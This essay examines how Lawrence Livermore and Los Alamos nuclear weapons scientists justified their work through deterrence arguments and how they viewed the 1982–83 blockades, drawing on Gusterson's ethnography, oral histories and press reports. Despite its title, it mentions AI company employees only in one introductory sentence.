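# How nuclear weapons scientists understood the protests against their work, and how AI company employees compare

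## The weapons laboratories, the protests and how the scientists were studied

During the Cold War two laboratories designed every nuclear weapon in the United States arsenal: Los Alamos, in northern New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, about forty miles east of San Francisco. In the early 1980s thousands of people came to the gates at Livermore to stop its staff from getting to work, and on one day in June 1982 police arrested more than 1,300 of them. Anthropologists, journalists and oral historians have recorded how the scientists explained their work and what they thought of the protesters. In recent years people have also protested at the offices of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, and these companies' employees can be compared with the weapons scientists.

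### Two laboratories and a university

Los Alamos designed the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), from the laboratory's own magazine, Science & Technology Review, traces Livermore's origin to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon. The physicist Edward Teller then redoubled his efforts to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb gets most of its energy from fusing a heavy form of hydrogen and can be far more powerful than one that only splits atoms. The new laboratory opened in 1952 with the backing of Ernest O. Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist it is named after. By early 1982 it employed 7,500 people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ellsberg, others arrested in protest at A-arms lab*. That June, the newspaper's *Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience* listed the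 warheads for the Polaris, Poseidon and Minuteman missiles among Livermore's designs, and reported that its staff were also working on laser and particle-beam weapons for use in space.

The Department of Energy funded both laboratories, and the University of California ran them under contract, so weapons designers were formally university employees. Campaigners against the arrangement described it in Science for the People's *Challenging the Weapons Labs* (1981). How much the university actually managed the laboratories was disputed. The Christian Science Monitor called it the nominal administrator, and Daniel Ellsberg, the former government adviser who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told the newspaper that it was "the front man without knowing what's going on". Governor Jerry Brown tried and failed to persuade the regents, the university's governing board, to end its ties with the laboratories.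 The university remained sole manager of Livermore until 1 October 2007, according to The Washington Times' *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. It is now a partner, with Bechtel and other contractors, in the company that runs Livermore for the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, according to the laboratory's anniversary book (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2022).

A weapons designer is a physicist or engineer who works out how a nuclear warhead will function. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who lived among Livermore's staff in the late 1980s, described the job in a 2008 interview with Helen Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner. A designer started from an existing weapon and looked for a way to make it smaller or lighter, or to get more explosive yield from less plutonium. Review committees compared the proposals of rival designers and chose only a few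 for test explosions. The chosen designers then worked for months with large teams of chemists, engineers and machinists, reaching seventy or eighty hours a week as the test approached. At the Nevada Test Site, crews lowered the device down a deep hole in a canister full of instruments, then filled the hole to keep radiation from escaping. The instruments had a fraction of a second to take their measurements before the explosion vaporised them. In the control room, the designers saw only needles flickering. A few hours later the ground usually collapsed into a crater. By the late 1980s a single test could cost $50 million, and the United States carried out about eighteen a year.

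Once a round of tests had settled a design, other plants manufactured the weapon, so Livermore's main product was tests, as Gusterson wrote in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*. A campaign to end testing threatened the laboratory more than any other form of arms control would have. The campaign eventually succeeded. A moratorium on American nuclear test explosions began in 1992 and became permanent in practice. The government then gave the laboratories a large budget for lasers, supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, which designers now use to judge whether ageing warheads still work.

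Designers said the purpose of their work was deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker could not accept. If deterrence works, a warhead serves its purpose without ever being used. A designer could therefore see himself as keeping the peace, a claim the protesters at the gates rejected.

### The blockades

Opponents of the laboratories had been organising for years before protesters first sat down in the road. In 1976 a few experienced peace activists founded the University of California Nuclear Weapons Labs Conversion Project. Its members told Science for the People that they chose the laboratories because they offered "a local handle" on an arms race that most people thought of as far away. The project first demanded that Livermore and Los Alamos convert from weapons to useful civilian work, that the university open its relationship with them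 to public review, and that independent experts assess the danger from the plutonium and other radioactive materials there. When the university resisted, the project also demanded that it cut all ties with the laboratories.

The project worked mostly by patient, legal means. Its members attended the university committee's meetings, published an alternative report, and sued Livermore for the right to leave their literature at its visitors' centre. They won, and one evening a public discussion of the arms race took place in the laboratory's auditorium. They also brought 4,000 people to a rally at the laboratory in a rainstorm in the spring of 1979. Two years later, by their own account, they had achieved none of their stated goals, and some of the most active members had drifted away.

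The Livermore Action Group, founded by Berkeley activists in October 1981, wanted to close the laboratory's gates. *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records* (Ets-Hokin, 2022) lists its aims as nuclear disarmament, the demilitarisation of American society and a fairer distribution of wealth, which went well beyond the conversion of two laboratories. Members formed "affinity groups" of neighbours, friends or fellow believers who looked after one another through arrest and jail, and each group sent a spokesperson to a council that made the decisions.

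Not everyone who opposed the arms race approved of such tactics or thought them necessary. The nuclear freeze campaign, by far the more respectable movement, used petitions and ballots to press both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Darnovsky, Van Scoy and Stallone (1982), in *It's About Times*, the newspaper of a Californian antinuclear alliance, feared that the freeze would "wind up limiting protest instead of building it". The disagreement matters for the evidence about the scientists because the anthropologist who studied them most closely had worked for the freeze campaign.

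The first blockade took place on 1 February 1982. Close to 750 people arrived by dawn and sat down at the entrances, and the laboratory's security force arrested more than 100, including Ellsberg, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Some later actions were tiny. On 1 March a handful of people blocked the south gate, and most of them got a week in the county jail, a participant recalled in Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012).

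The blockade of Monday 21 June 1982 was the fifth since February and by far the largest. Protesters had covered every entrance before daybreak, and police began making arrests at 5:30, while cars full of laboratory staff waited in the road. *Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982) described how the demonstrators prolonged the blockade by sitting down in waves, with a new line forming further along each time officers cleared one. Supporters known as "minglers", who did not intend to go to jail, filled out each line and stepped away as the police moved in. By 1:30 in the afternoon police had arrested 1,332 of about 4,000 protesters, including 24 juveniles, and they arrested 89 more the next day. Jack Kahn, an associate director of the laboratory, estimated that Monday's security cost between $500,000 and $1 million. The authorities reduced the charges to jaywalking to spare the county the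 expense of jury trials, and everyone was free by midnight on Wednesday.

The sheriff's office told The Christian Science Monitor that police had arrested more than 1,000 people by nine in the morning, and Ets-Hokin gives 1,360 arrests and 7,000 demonstrators over two days. Stallone's arrest figures are probably the best available. He wrote for a newspaper on the protesters' side, but he gives a time and a breakdown, and his figures are consistent with the sheriff's number from earlier the same day. The size of the crowd is less certain, but 4,000 is a reasonable estimate for the Monday.

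A year later, on 20 June 1983, the group tried again, and about 1,000 officers were waiting. Stallone (1983) reported in *LAG blockades Livermore Lab, sits in at jail* that between 2,500 and 4,000 people took part and that police arrested 980 adults and 72 juveniles. This time the county prosecutor tried to discourage further blockades by asking for two years' probation, under which anyone who joined another one would risk up to six months in jail. Most of the prisoners refused to leave the circus tents where the county was holding them, so they could not be arraigned. The tents cost the county $20,000 a day. After more than a week the prosecutor dropped the demand for probation, the judges settled on eight days in jail or a $240 fine, and those who chose jail left on 4 July. The participant who wrote for Waging Nonviolence remembered 1,100 arrests and two weeks in custody. The number of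 arrests is a little high, but the time is about right for anyone who stayed to the end.

The prisoners had also tried to remove the judge, John Lewis, for bias. He belonged to a local discussion society that often met in laboratory buildings and that, according to one of their lawyers, laboratory employees had set up. Whether or not the complaint was justified, it suggests how close-knit the town was. The people the blockaders held up in their cars were neighbours who belonged to the same clubs and churches, while a demonstrator from Berkeley was a visitor.

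The mass blockades then ended. The organisers held none in 1984 because, Ets-Hokin writes, they feared it would be a smaller repeat of the earlier ones, and the group dissolved in 1985. Smaller protests have continued since. Police arrested 37 people at the laboratory on one day in April 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, and 40 of about 500 on Good Friday 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 Protesters Arrested*. In June 1993, about 200 people marched to the gates to demand an extension of the test moratorium, which was due to lapse, and officers arrested at least 97 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *97 Arrested in Protest Over Nuclear Testing*. Kelley and Yundt (2025), in *Nine people block entrance to Livermore Lab*, counted around 100 people at the west gate on the eightieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima.

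Los Alamos had no comparable protests at its gates. Livermore lay within an hour's drive of several universities and a large population with a habit of protest, while Los Alamos is a small, remote town that exists because of the laboratory. Much of the protest against Los Alamos's work took place elsewhere and was also directed at Livermore. The Los Angeles Times' *Senior Citizens Arrested in UC Nuclear Protest* reported that in 1985 about 200 people, many of them elderly, demonstrated at the University of California's headquarters in Berkeley over its ties to the two laboratories, and that police arrested 28. In 1990 some 1,500 people protested at the Nevada Test Site against the university's part in weapons research. The Los Angeles Times' *7 UCI Students Held at Nevada Nuclear Test Range* put the arrests at nearly 600 by the end of the first day. A Los Alamos designer could read about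 these protests in the newspapers and seldom have to drive past one, so what Livermore's scientists said about living with protest may not apply to him.

### An activist moves to Livermore

The closest study of those scientists is Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996), an ethnography, which is a study in which the researcher lives among a group and records how its members talk and act. Gusterson had earlier worked for the freeze campaign in San Francisco, which once sent him to a high school to debate Tom Ramos, a Livermore weapons designer. In *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, a New York Times interview by Dreifus (2002), he said he was shocked to find that he liked Ramos. He was by then a graduate student at Stanford, or about to become one, and was supposed to go to Africa, but he began to think about studying Livermore instead.

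Gusterson's adviser sent him to see the father of an undergraduate in the department. The father, a designer who had escaped from North Korea as a young man, asked whether Gusterson had brought a notebook, then talked about his own life for three hours. He introduced Gusterson to colleagues, and Gusterson asked each person he interviewed to suggest others. Meanwhile, Gusterson moved into the town, where he shared houses with laboratory employees, ate lunch in the laboratory cafeteria, and went to a different church each Sunday. He also joined the singles' group and, as he told Caldicott, the basketball and baseball teams. He always told people who he was and what he was doing.

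Gusterson could not watch the scientists work, because designing warheads is secret and he was a British citizen. Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, points out that the book therefore rests on interviews and not on participant observation, the anthropologist's usual method of taking part in what people do. Gusterson saw the scientists at lunch, at church and on the baseball field, but he had to rely on what they told him about what happened at their desks and in meetings. This limits what his fieldwork can establish about the protests. If designers argued about the demonstrators in a classified meeting, or avoided the subject there, he would know only if somebody told him afterwards. The interviews did sometimes bring out things that had gone unsaid elsewhere. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book in MIT Technology Review, reports that one wife learned what her husband's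 project was only because she sat in on his interview.

Published accounts differ on when Gusterson did this fieldwork and how long it lasted. Dreifus writes that he had studied weapons scientists since 1984. In his Institute for Advanced Study essay, Gusterson says he arrived in Livermore in 1987, in his third year as a graduate student. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* also gives 1987 and places the debate with the designer three years earlier. The two dates could both be right if he became interested in 1984 and moved in 1987. He told Caldicott he stayed two years, MIT Technology Review gives two and a half, and Yee gives "several". He also went back over the following decades and did fieldwork at Los Alamos, so a longer figure may also be correct.

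Gusterson came to Livermore in 1987, after the blockades of 1982 and 1983 and two years after the group behind them had broken up. His subjects were therefore describing the thousands of protesters at the gates from memory, though smaller protests continued while he was there and, by his account, the laboratories were still on the defensive.

He also changed. He had arrived with nightmares about nuclear war, and he told Dreifus that over time he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and the nightmares stopped. This could mean that he understood his subjects or that he had come to side with them, but there is reason to doubt that he took their side. MIT News reported in 1996 that he now saw the scientists' work as "important and honorable", but in the sentence it quotes from his book, those words describe what the designer in the high school debate believed. Talking to Caldicott twelve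 years later, he was still sharply critical, and recalled sending a copy of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a designer who denied that it committed the United States to ending the arms race. MIT Technology Review objected instead that he was so careful to present scientists and protesters as holding rival beliefs that he declined to say who was right.

The scientists had some chance to respond. Yee notes that *Nuclear Rites* closes with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people in it, among them laboratory workers, church leaders and activists. When Gusterson gave a talk on his research, one hydrogen-bomb designer came in a loincloth with a goat's head that had a rattle inside, and shook it each time Gusterson made a point.

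### Other witnesses, and who is missing

Three other books cover what one anthropologist could not. *The Nuclear Borderlands* (2006), by the anthropologist Joseph Masco, describes the Los Alamos scientists alongside their Pueblo and Hispanic neighbours and local anti-nuclear activists in northern New Mexico after the Cold War. *Star Warriors* (1985), by the New York Times science writer William Broad, portrays a group of young Livermore physicists working on space weapons. Debra Rosenthal interviewed weapons workers in New Mexico for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990).

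The remaining material is oral history, recorded interviews in which people recount their past, often decades later. The American Institute of Physics has a large collection of interviews with physicists, including some who spent their careers at the two laboratories. The Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, interviewed people who had worked at the site and people who had protested against it.

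Recollections from years later are particularly unreliable here. A designer who looked back from the 1990s or later knew that the Cold War had ended without a nuclear war, which he could not have known in June 1982, with demonstrators on the road in front of his car. He may well remember being surer than he was. The test moratorium also changed his situation. Before 1992 he was defending a programme that his critics wanted to stop, but afterwards he was often mourning its end, which could lead him to blame the protesters or hardly think of them at all.

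The most serious difficulty is a selection effect, a distortion caused by interviewing only some of the people concerned. Gusterson found his subjects through people at the laboratory, who referred him to colleagues. Five years later, they would have been less likely to suggest someone who had resigned in distress in 1982, and that person might have left town. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the blockades seriously troubled fifty people at Livermore and twenty of them left. An interviewer who arrived afterwards and spoke only to current staff would find at most thirty troubled people and no departures, so the laboratory would look calmer than it had been. Gusterson (2005) also observed that many older designers chose to retire when testing stopped, so later interviews with working designers missed them as well.

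Gusterson did reach at least one person who had turned away from weapons work. According to MIT Technology Review, a scientist in *Nuclear Rites* had been terrified when he witnessed an above-ground explosion, and he eventually left the field. The oral historians could also interview retired people. But most of the people in these records stayed, and nearly all of them report that the protests did not change their minds. Part of the reason for that near agreement is that people whose minds had changed were harder to find.

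## Why the scientists thought their work was right

Gusterson moved to Livermore expecting to find Reagan Republicans who feared communist domination. He told Caldicott that he found liberals as well as conservatives, and in a public talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he said that most of those he got to know were liberals. Some had protested the Vietnam War as students or worked in the civil rights movement, and some gave money to environmental causes. He told Dreifus that Los Alamos was somewhat more Republican. These are his impressions of the people he met, not survey results.

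The laboratory's managers seem to have been more conservative. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who had publicly criticised the laboratory since the mid-1970s, wrote in *At Peace With the Bomb* (1989) that many of the top managers, possibly most, were fairly hawkish and saw the Soviet Union as a permanent threat. He said people who disagreed did not rise to high positions. DeWitt had a grievance, since his criticism had not helped his career, but his account is compatible with Gusterson's because a laboratory can employ many liberal physicists and promote few of them.

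Gusterson told Caldicott and MIT News that about three-quarters of the people he interviewed were active Christians, though in his talk he said about 70 per cent. Most belonged to mainline churches such as the Catholic, Methodist, Episcopalian and Lutheran. The rest included Jews, atheists and three Buddhists, according to McMaster University's *Writing Problems*, a teaching page that summarises his work. Most of the Christians saw little conflict between their faith and their jobs, although churches criticised the laboratory in the 1980s. A few evangelical designers told Gusterson that their work was part of God's plan to end the world in fire. He found them the most troubling people to get to know. Their colleagues justified the bomb by saying that nobody would ever use it, but these few expected it to be used and saw that as the fulfilment of prophecy.

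### Why they took the job

When Gusterson asked scientists why they had taken jobs at a weapons laboratory, they said little about politics or wanting to design bombs. They described a relaxed place where nobody had to wear a tie and people worked in teams with the newest lasers and supercomputers. One called it "the ultimate toy shop", according to MIT Technology Review. A university career would have meant endless grant proposals and a fight for tenure, and industry would have restricted their research. DeWitt added high pay, job security and generous pensions. A young designer called Richard in *Nuclear Rites* complained that a physics graduate could find almost no job outside the military-industrial complex, according to a bookseller's notice that quotes him. A professor who had trained several weapons scientists told Gusterson that his gentler students went to the laboratories and the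 cut-throat ones became professors.

Ramos, the designer whom Gusterson had debated at the high school, described choosing to work at Livermore in Zierler's *Interview of Thomas Ramos* (2021), an oral history for the American Institute of Physics. In 1981 he had offers from Livermore and from Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Fermilab mainly wanted him to manage a facility for other people's experiments, while Livermore would let him do research himself. He had never dreamed of designing nuclear weapons and hesitated over that part of the offer. He chose Livermore because the work suited him better, and a day of January weather in Chicago had also made California attractive.

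Others had reasons more closely tied to the weapons themselves. Gusterson's first informant, who had escaped from North Korea, wanted to contribute to the struggle against communism. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Debra Rosenthal's book, a Los Alamos physicist told her that "stars and bombs are a lot alike", except that nobody gets to design a star. A Japanese-American designer at Livermore, whom Gusterson calls Sylvia, had an aunt who witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. Sylvia found the work interesting, but she thought she had joined mostly because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself what was going on.

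Paul Brown, a Livermore weapons scientist, gave national security more weight. In *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989), a paper for a conference on the ethics of military research, he wrote that most weapons scientists he knew were drawn as much by a sense of doing something important for the country as by the difficulty of the physics. Writing for ethicists may have affected his emphasis. But he also wrote that he and his colleagues realised only in the course of the work that they had taken on responsibility for weapons that could threaten civilisation, so on his account, too, at least some of the moral thinking came after they took the job.

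The scientists' agreement with the moral argument is weaker evidence for it because physicists who already had the job, the colleagues and the pension had a lot to lose if they found it unconvincing. The argument could still be right, since a person can take a job for the pay and later discover good reasons for doing it.

### The argument from deterrence

Brown's paper contains most of the scientists' moral argument, and Gusterson and DeWitt both heard shorter versions from many people. It runs as follows:

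1. Nuclear weapons prevent major war, because no government will start a war that could destroy its own country.
2. They do so only if they work and if adversaries believe that they work.
3. Weapons designers keep them working and keep them credible.
4. Weapons designers therefore save lives, and the weapons will never be used.

One scientist told Gusterson he was proud of having saved millions of lives by preventing a third world war. The idea that the bomb could prevent war dates from the wartime project. Willie Higinbotham, an electronics specialist at Los Alamos, wrote to his mother that he was not a bit proud of the work, but that the bomb might be devastating enough to force people to be peaceful. His letter appears in *Historical Objections from Scientists Working on the First Bomb*, a set of extracts posted by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons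 work. The argument has continued since the Cold War. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Voices of deterrence* (2024), a staff member who trains weapons production workers described herself as having a pacifist worldview and said that supporting deterrence was consistent with it. The article appeared in the laboratory's own magazine, which was unlikely to include anyone who disagreed.

Some scientists used an argument that didn't depend on deterrence: somebody would build these weapons, so a careful person should. A woman engineer at Los Alamos told Rosenthal that the work had to be done and she might as well do it so that it would be done right, but added that this was probably a cop-out (extracted from Rosenthal's book in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*). Her criticism seems fair unless she made the result safer than her replacement would have. Otherwise, the same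 argument would justify taking part in any harmful project that was going ahead anyway.

Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles, said it was more moral to build weapons that protect people than weapons that threaten them. Brown found this difficult to refute, but he reported that opinions at Livermore varied widely on what such a system could achieve. The laboratory's own analysis found that an early version, which would have used rockets based in space, would need ten times as many of them against a modernised Soviet force. The American Catholic bishops said that the moral character of the plan depended more on its consequences than on its intent, a test that also applies to deterrence.

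### The war protester's choice

One of Gusterson's subjects had protested against the Vietnam War in graduate school. When he finished his degree, there were few jobs in physics, and he saw his choice as between conventional and nuclear weapons. He reasoned that conventional weapons designers make things that actually kill people, while nuclear weapons designers save lives by strengthening deterrence. Gusterson told Caldicott about a scientist, perhaps the same man, who thought conventional weapons work was immoral and felt cleaner designing a bomb that could destroy a city than he would have felt working on napalm. Several others also compared their work favorably with work on napalm or land mines.

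The protester's reasoning had some basis, because he was comparing what he expected each weapon to do. In those years American forces were dropping napalm on villages, while nuclear warheads stayed in their silos. But a nuclear war would kill so many people that even a tiny change in its likelihood could matter more than a napalm designer's work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an improved napalm bomb would certainly kill 10,000 people and that a nuclear war would kill 200 million. If the protester's nuclear work raised the chance of that war by more than one in 20,000, he would have caused fewer expected deaths by designing the napalm. If it lowered the chance by one in 20,000, it saved as many people, on average, as the napalm would have killed. He could not have estimated his effect on the chance of war anywhere near that precisely.

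He also objected to making weapons that his government was going to use, rather than to conventional weapons as such. A tank that stood in West Germany throughout the Cold War deterred an attack without firing a shot, so by his reasoning its designer was as innocent as he was. His objection would have been a good reason to refuse napalm work in 1970, but it does not show that warheads are harmless.

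One objection to his choice does not depend on the odds. Deterrence is a threat to kill civilians on an enormous scale, and many people think it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. Michael May, a former director of Livermore, acknowledged that the policy holds the adversary's whole population hostage, in an essay for *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a collection Brad Roberts edited at the laboratory. In 1983 the Catholic bishops gave deterrence only conditional and temporary acceptance, so a Catholic designer could continue his work with his church's permission, provided he saw deterrence as an interim measure.

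### Whether the weapons would never be used

Brown thought that each year without a major war between the superpowers added to the evidence that deterrence worked, and by then the policy had lasted 43 years. The science writer Sarah Scoles heard the same belief, in very similar words, from staff at all the weapons laboratories. In *Los Alamos And The Beginning Of Our Nuclear Age*, an extract from her 2024 book, she objects that nobody can test this belief, because nobody can rerun those decades without the bomb. She adds that the inventor of dynamite also expected his invention to end large wars.

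Forty-three years without nuclear war are some evidence that deterrence worked, but weaker evidence than Brown supposed. If the chance of nuclear war had been one per cent every year, there would still have been about a 65 per cent chance of getting through 43 years without one. At the same rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is about 63 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the record up to 1989 whether the system was safe or would probably have failed within a few generations. May, who believes that deterrence worked, also credits the alliances, the rebuilding of Europe and Japan, and a dividing line in Europe that both sides recognised.

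Yet when Gusterson asked the scientists whether anyone would ever use the weapons they worked on, they told him, "No, of course not." The argument does not justify that confidence, because even if deterrence makes war much less likely, war remains possible. Brown himself quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye's point that weapons with no possibility of use would deter nobody. Brown was more careful than many of his colleagues. He wrote that he hoped nobody would use the weapons, and that the lasting solutions would be political and social. Technology could only help people survive until then, or "buy time", as a close colleague of his put it. This is the most defensible version of the argument, and a designer who accepts it has to care about what politicians do with the time.

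An accident or a mistaken order could also start a war that no government wanted. *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* (2019) argues that everyone's security depends on the assumption that governments can continuously maintain a massive threat and never carry it out. The laboratories respond by pointing to their work on safety, whose aim staff summarise as "always, never", meaning that a bomb must always explode when it is supposed to and never when it is not. But even a warhead that works perfectly can't stop a president from ordering a launch because he misread a radar warning. May conceded in 2023 that deterrence leaves whole populations exposed to a misunderstood decision, a failure of communication or an accident.

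Gusterson told Caldicott that Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist and opponent of nuclear weapons, called the scientists' certainty a form of denial. Brown answered this kind of criticism with Nye's complaint that critics diagnosed their opponents with "the disease of nuclearism" and made up theories about their motives without answering their arguments. Nye's point is logically correct, because the argument for deterrence could be sound even if everyone who believed it were in denial. But Lifton was explaining why people were more certain than their argument justified, and psychology is relevant to that. His diagnosis does not fit everyone, including Sylvia, who went to Livermore because she was afraid of the weapons.

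### Whether deterrence needed new warheads

Even if deterrence works, the United States may not have needed Livermore to keep designing new bombs. Brown distinguished minimum deterrence, in which a country keeps only enough weapons to inflict overwhelming harm on an attacker, from what he called dynamic deterrence, in which it keeps modernising its arsenal as its adversary's forces change. The former defence secretary Robert McNamara thought minimum deterrence required five hundred weapons at most. Only dynamic deterrence gives designers a steady supply of work, and Brown favoured it. May later wrote that the Cold War arsenals were probably more than ten times larger than deterrence required.

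Some physicists at Livermore also accused the laboratory of creating the need for its own services. According to Brown, who disagreed, they said it had deliberately designed warheads that would need further test explosions to stay reliable, which made a test ban harder to accept. Events after 1992 partly support these critics. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a paper by an anthropologist who spent six years inside Los Alamos, reports that nearly fifteen years without a test had brought no open challenge to the credibility of the American deterrent. Designers can reply that the government was spending billions of dollars a year on other ways for them to check the warheads.

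Credibility may also depend on more than a designer's skill. Ramos, who worked on a laser meant to destroy Soviet missiles, told Zierler that exaggerated American claims about it might have helped, because Soviet leaders had to consider that the claims could be true. If so, Soviet leaders were deterred by what they believed about American weapons, and a slightly lighter or more efficient warhead added little unless they would otherwise have doubted those weapons.

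Designing new warheads was also hard to reconcile with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States ratified in 1970. Gusterson told Caldicott that Article VI of the treaty commits the established nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and eliminate their weapons. He found that most people at the laboratories in the late 1980s and early 1990s had never heard of this commitment. Brown's paper discusses treaties on testing and missile defence but does not mention this one. Brown did describe arms control as part of everything the laboratories did, and said that their knowledge of weapons helped to verify agreements, but DeWitt wrote that managers resisted any arms control that might interfere with weapons work. Article VI binds governments, so it did not forbid a physicist to design a bomb. But a scientist who justified his work by saying that it gave time for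 a political solution should have known that his government had already promised to seek one.

### Who could be trusted with the bomb

Most of the scientists thought that Western countries were stable and rational enough to have nuclear weapons, but that countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea were not. Some thought it would be unethical to do the same job in those countries. The Los Alamos engineer who called her reasoning a cop-out had first overcome her doubts by reflecting that countries without her Christian ethics were building weapons. Gusterson saw casual racism in this view of other countries, and pointed out that only the United States had ever used the bomb.

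This belief also weakens the argument for deterrence. If fear of retaliation restrains governments, it should restrain Iran too. If it restrains only rational and stable governments, peace depends on every nuclear power remaining rational and stable for as long as the weapons exist. Gusterson thought the scientists had a stunted political imagination and treated the international order of their time as permanent. The scientists said nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, but South Africa gave up its own bombs, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up those they inherited from the Soviet Union.

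The laboratories have a better reply that does not rank nations by maturity. Matt Johnson, who leads the Los Alamos division that works on warheads' plutonium cores, said in 2024 that allies go without their own bombs because they rely on American ones, and that an arms race could follow if they stopped trusting that protection. Fewer nuclear powers probably mean fewer chances for a fatal mistake, whoever governs them. That is a reason for the United States to protect its allies, but it gives unprotected countries no reason not to build the bomb.

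## How the scientists saw the demonstrators

Thousands of protesters sat down in the road to keep weapons designers from getting to work, including designers who believed that their warheads kept the peace. Most of the evidence about what the designers thought of the protesters comes from managers, spokesmen and police officers who dealt with the protests as part of their jobs, and from protesters who remembered what someone on the other side had said to them, so we know more about how the laboratories handled the protests than about what the designers thought.

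### At the gates

The blockades gave the two sides little chance to talk. On the morning of 21 June 1982, laboratory staff sat in stopped cars while officers cleared the road ahead. According to Stallone, the officers told each new row of blockaders which law they were breaking, posed for photographs, and then handcuffed the blockaders and led them off one at a time, dragging those who would not walk. Dozens of cameras and legal observers recorded the arrests. The highway patrol mostly used little force, but some officers from other agencies, in riot gear, shoved people and used wrist locks.

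Anne Symens-Bucher, a Catholic peace activist, served a twenty-four-day sentence for a protest at Livermore in the early 1980s. In Becker's *Interview with Anne Symens-Bucher* (2007), an oral history, she recalled that protests there were so confrontational that "you wouldn't even dream of trying to have a conversation with somebody", and talking was not part of the role she was playing. The scientists avoided peace activists' meetings because of security rules, according to MIT Technology Review.

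There had been more contact before the blockades. In 1979 members of the Labs Conversion Project handed out leaflets in the laboratory's cafeteria. They told Science for the People that, after they won their lawsuit, they could also use the auditorium, but only if an employee requested it for them. They held an evening discussion of the arms race there, so at least one employee presumably made the request.

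### What the laboratories made of the protesters

The most sympathetic view on record came from Jack Kahn, the associate director who also estimated what the June 1982 blockade cost. He told The Christian Science Monitor that the goals of the employees and the protesters were "similar, but our approach is significantly different". He said a country had to negotiate from strength to achieve peace. This was a generous view of people who were blocking the laboratory's gates, but it also helped the laboratory's case. If the two sides disagreed only about how to achieve peace, the laboratory could claim to know more about that.

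The blockaders disagreed with Kahn about more than method. The Livermore Action Group wanted nuclear disarmament, while deterrence requires a country to keep its nuclear weapons. The two sides shared only the broad goal of preventing nuclear war, which almost everybody shares. Kahn was also speaking for the laboratory to a national newspaper, so his remark may be weak evidence of what designers said to one another.

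James Merlino, a sheriff's officer who spent twenty-one years at the Nevada Test Site, took a similar view. He told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that the protesters' idea was good in some respects, but that the United States could not give up testing while the Soviet Union continued, and he doubted that Americans could know what the Soviets were doing. His objection is weak against the freeze campaign, which asked both superpowers to stop, but stronger against people who were trying to close one American laboratory.

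Others thought the protesters were frightened because they knew too little. In early 1990 the Department of Energy held four public hearings on a proposed plutonium building at Los Alamos, and hundreds of people came, nearly all of them opposed. Los Alamos Study Group's *How to Understand Anti-Nuclear Hysteria*, an essay by a critic of the laboratory, reports that some scientists believed that the less people knew about nuclear matters, the more they feared them. It also quotes Vernon Kerr calling such people "anti-nuclear weenies". The essay does not say who Kerr was, so he may not have been a scientist.

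Those scientists may have been right that people who know more about radiation fear it less, but wrong about why. Learning about radiation may reduce fear because the danger turns out to be small, but people who are not much afraid of radiation are also more likely to make a career of working with it. The essay agrees with the scientists that ten millirems (a measure of radiation dose) a year from a nuclear facility is far less than the 125 that everyone receives from natural sources, or the 325 including radon gas. But it also points out that the department's plants had released hundreds of tons of uranium dust in Ohio and millions of pounds of mercury in Tennessee while officials denied that anything dangerous was happening. Someone who knew nothing about millirems but distrusted the officials would have been right about those plants.

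The laboratories also contributed to the ignorance they complained of. *Earth Day at Livermore is Like Brotherhood Week at Auschwitz* (Aron, 1981), an article in Science for the People, describes a visit to an environmental exhibition at the Livermore laboratory a week after the discovery of a plutonium leak. The exhibition did not mention plutonium. When Adrianne Aron, a psychologist from Berkeley, pointed this out, a chemist there told her that a piece of paper could stop plutonium's radiation and that nobody likes radiation anyway. The chemist was right about plutonium outside the body, but a speck of it in the lungs can cause cancer, which Aron believed the chemist knew.

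Many of the blockaders were afraid of nuclear war, though, and knowing about plutonium didn't qualify anyone to say how likely that was.

The people responsible for security thought about threats. In the week before the 1979 rally, two Japanese Buddhists fasted at the visitors' centre, praying and beating drums from sunrise to sunset in front of pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the Conversion Project, the laboratory's head of security told one of its members that he knew the Buddhists had mirrors and were trying to blow out the television tube that monitored the grounds, but that his staff could replace it in fifteen seconds. The story comes only from the protesters, who told it to a friendly magazine two years later. They also said they had anonymously received a laboratory bulletin on the "anti-nuclear community", labelled "Information Bulletin # 1". If so, the laboratory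 had begun collecting information about its opponents well before the first blockade.

By the 1990s the tone was calmer. *Use common sense when dealing with protesters* (1996), a notice to staff at an unnamed laboratory, told employees to stay put if protesters blocked the road and let the police deal with it. It warned that protesters sometimes wanted a confrontation in front of the media to make employees look bad. After police arrested thirty-seven people at Livermore's Good Friday protest in 2013, the laboratory's spokesman said that "from every perspective, it went well" (Thomas, 2013, *37 arrested at Livermore Lab Good Friday protest*). His remark suggests that the laboratory no longer saw such protests as much of a threat.

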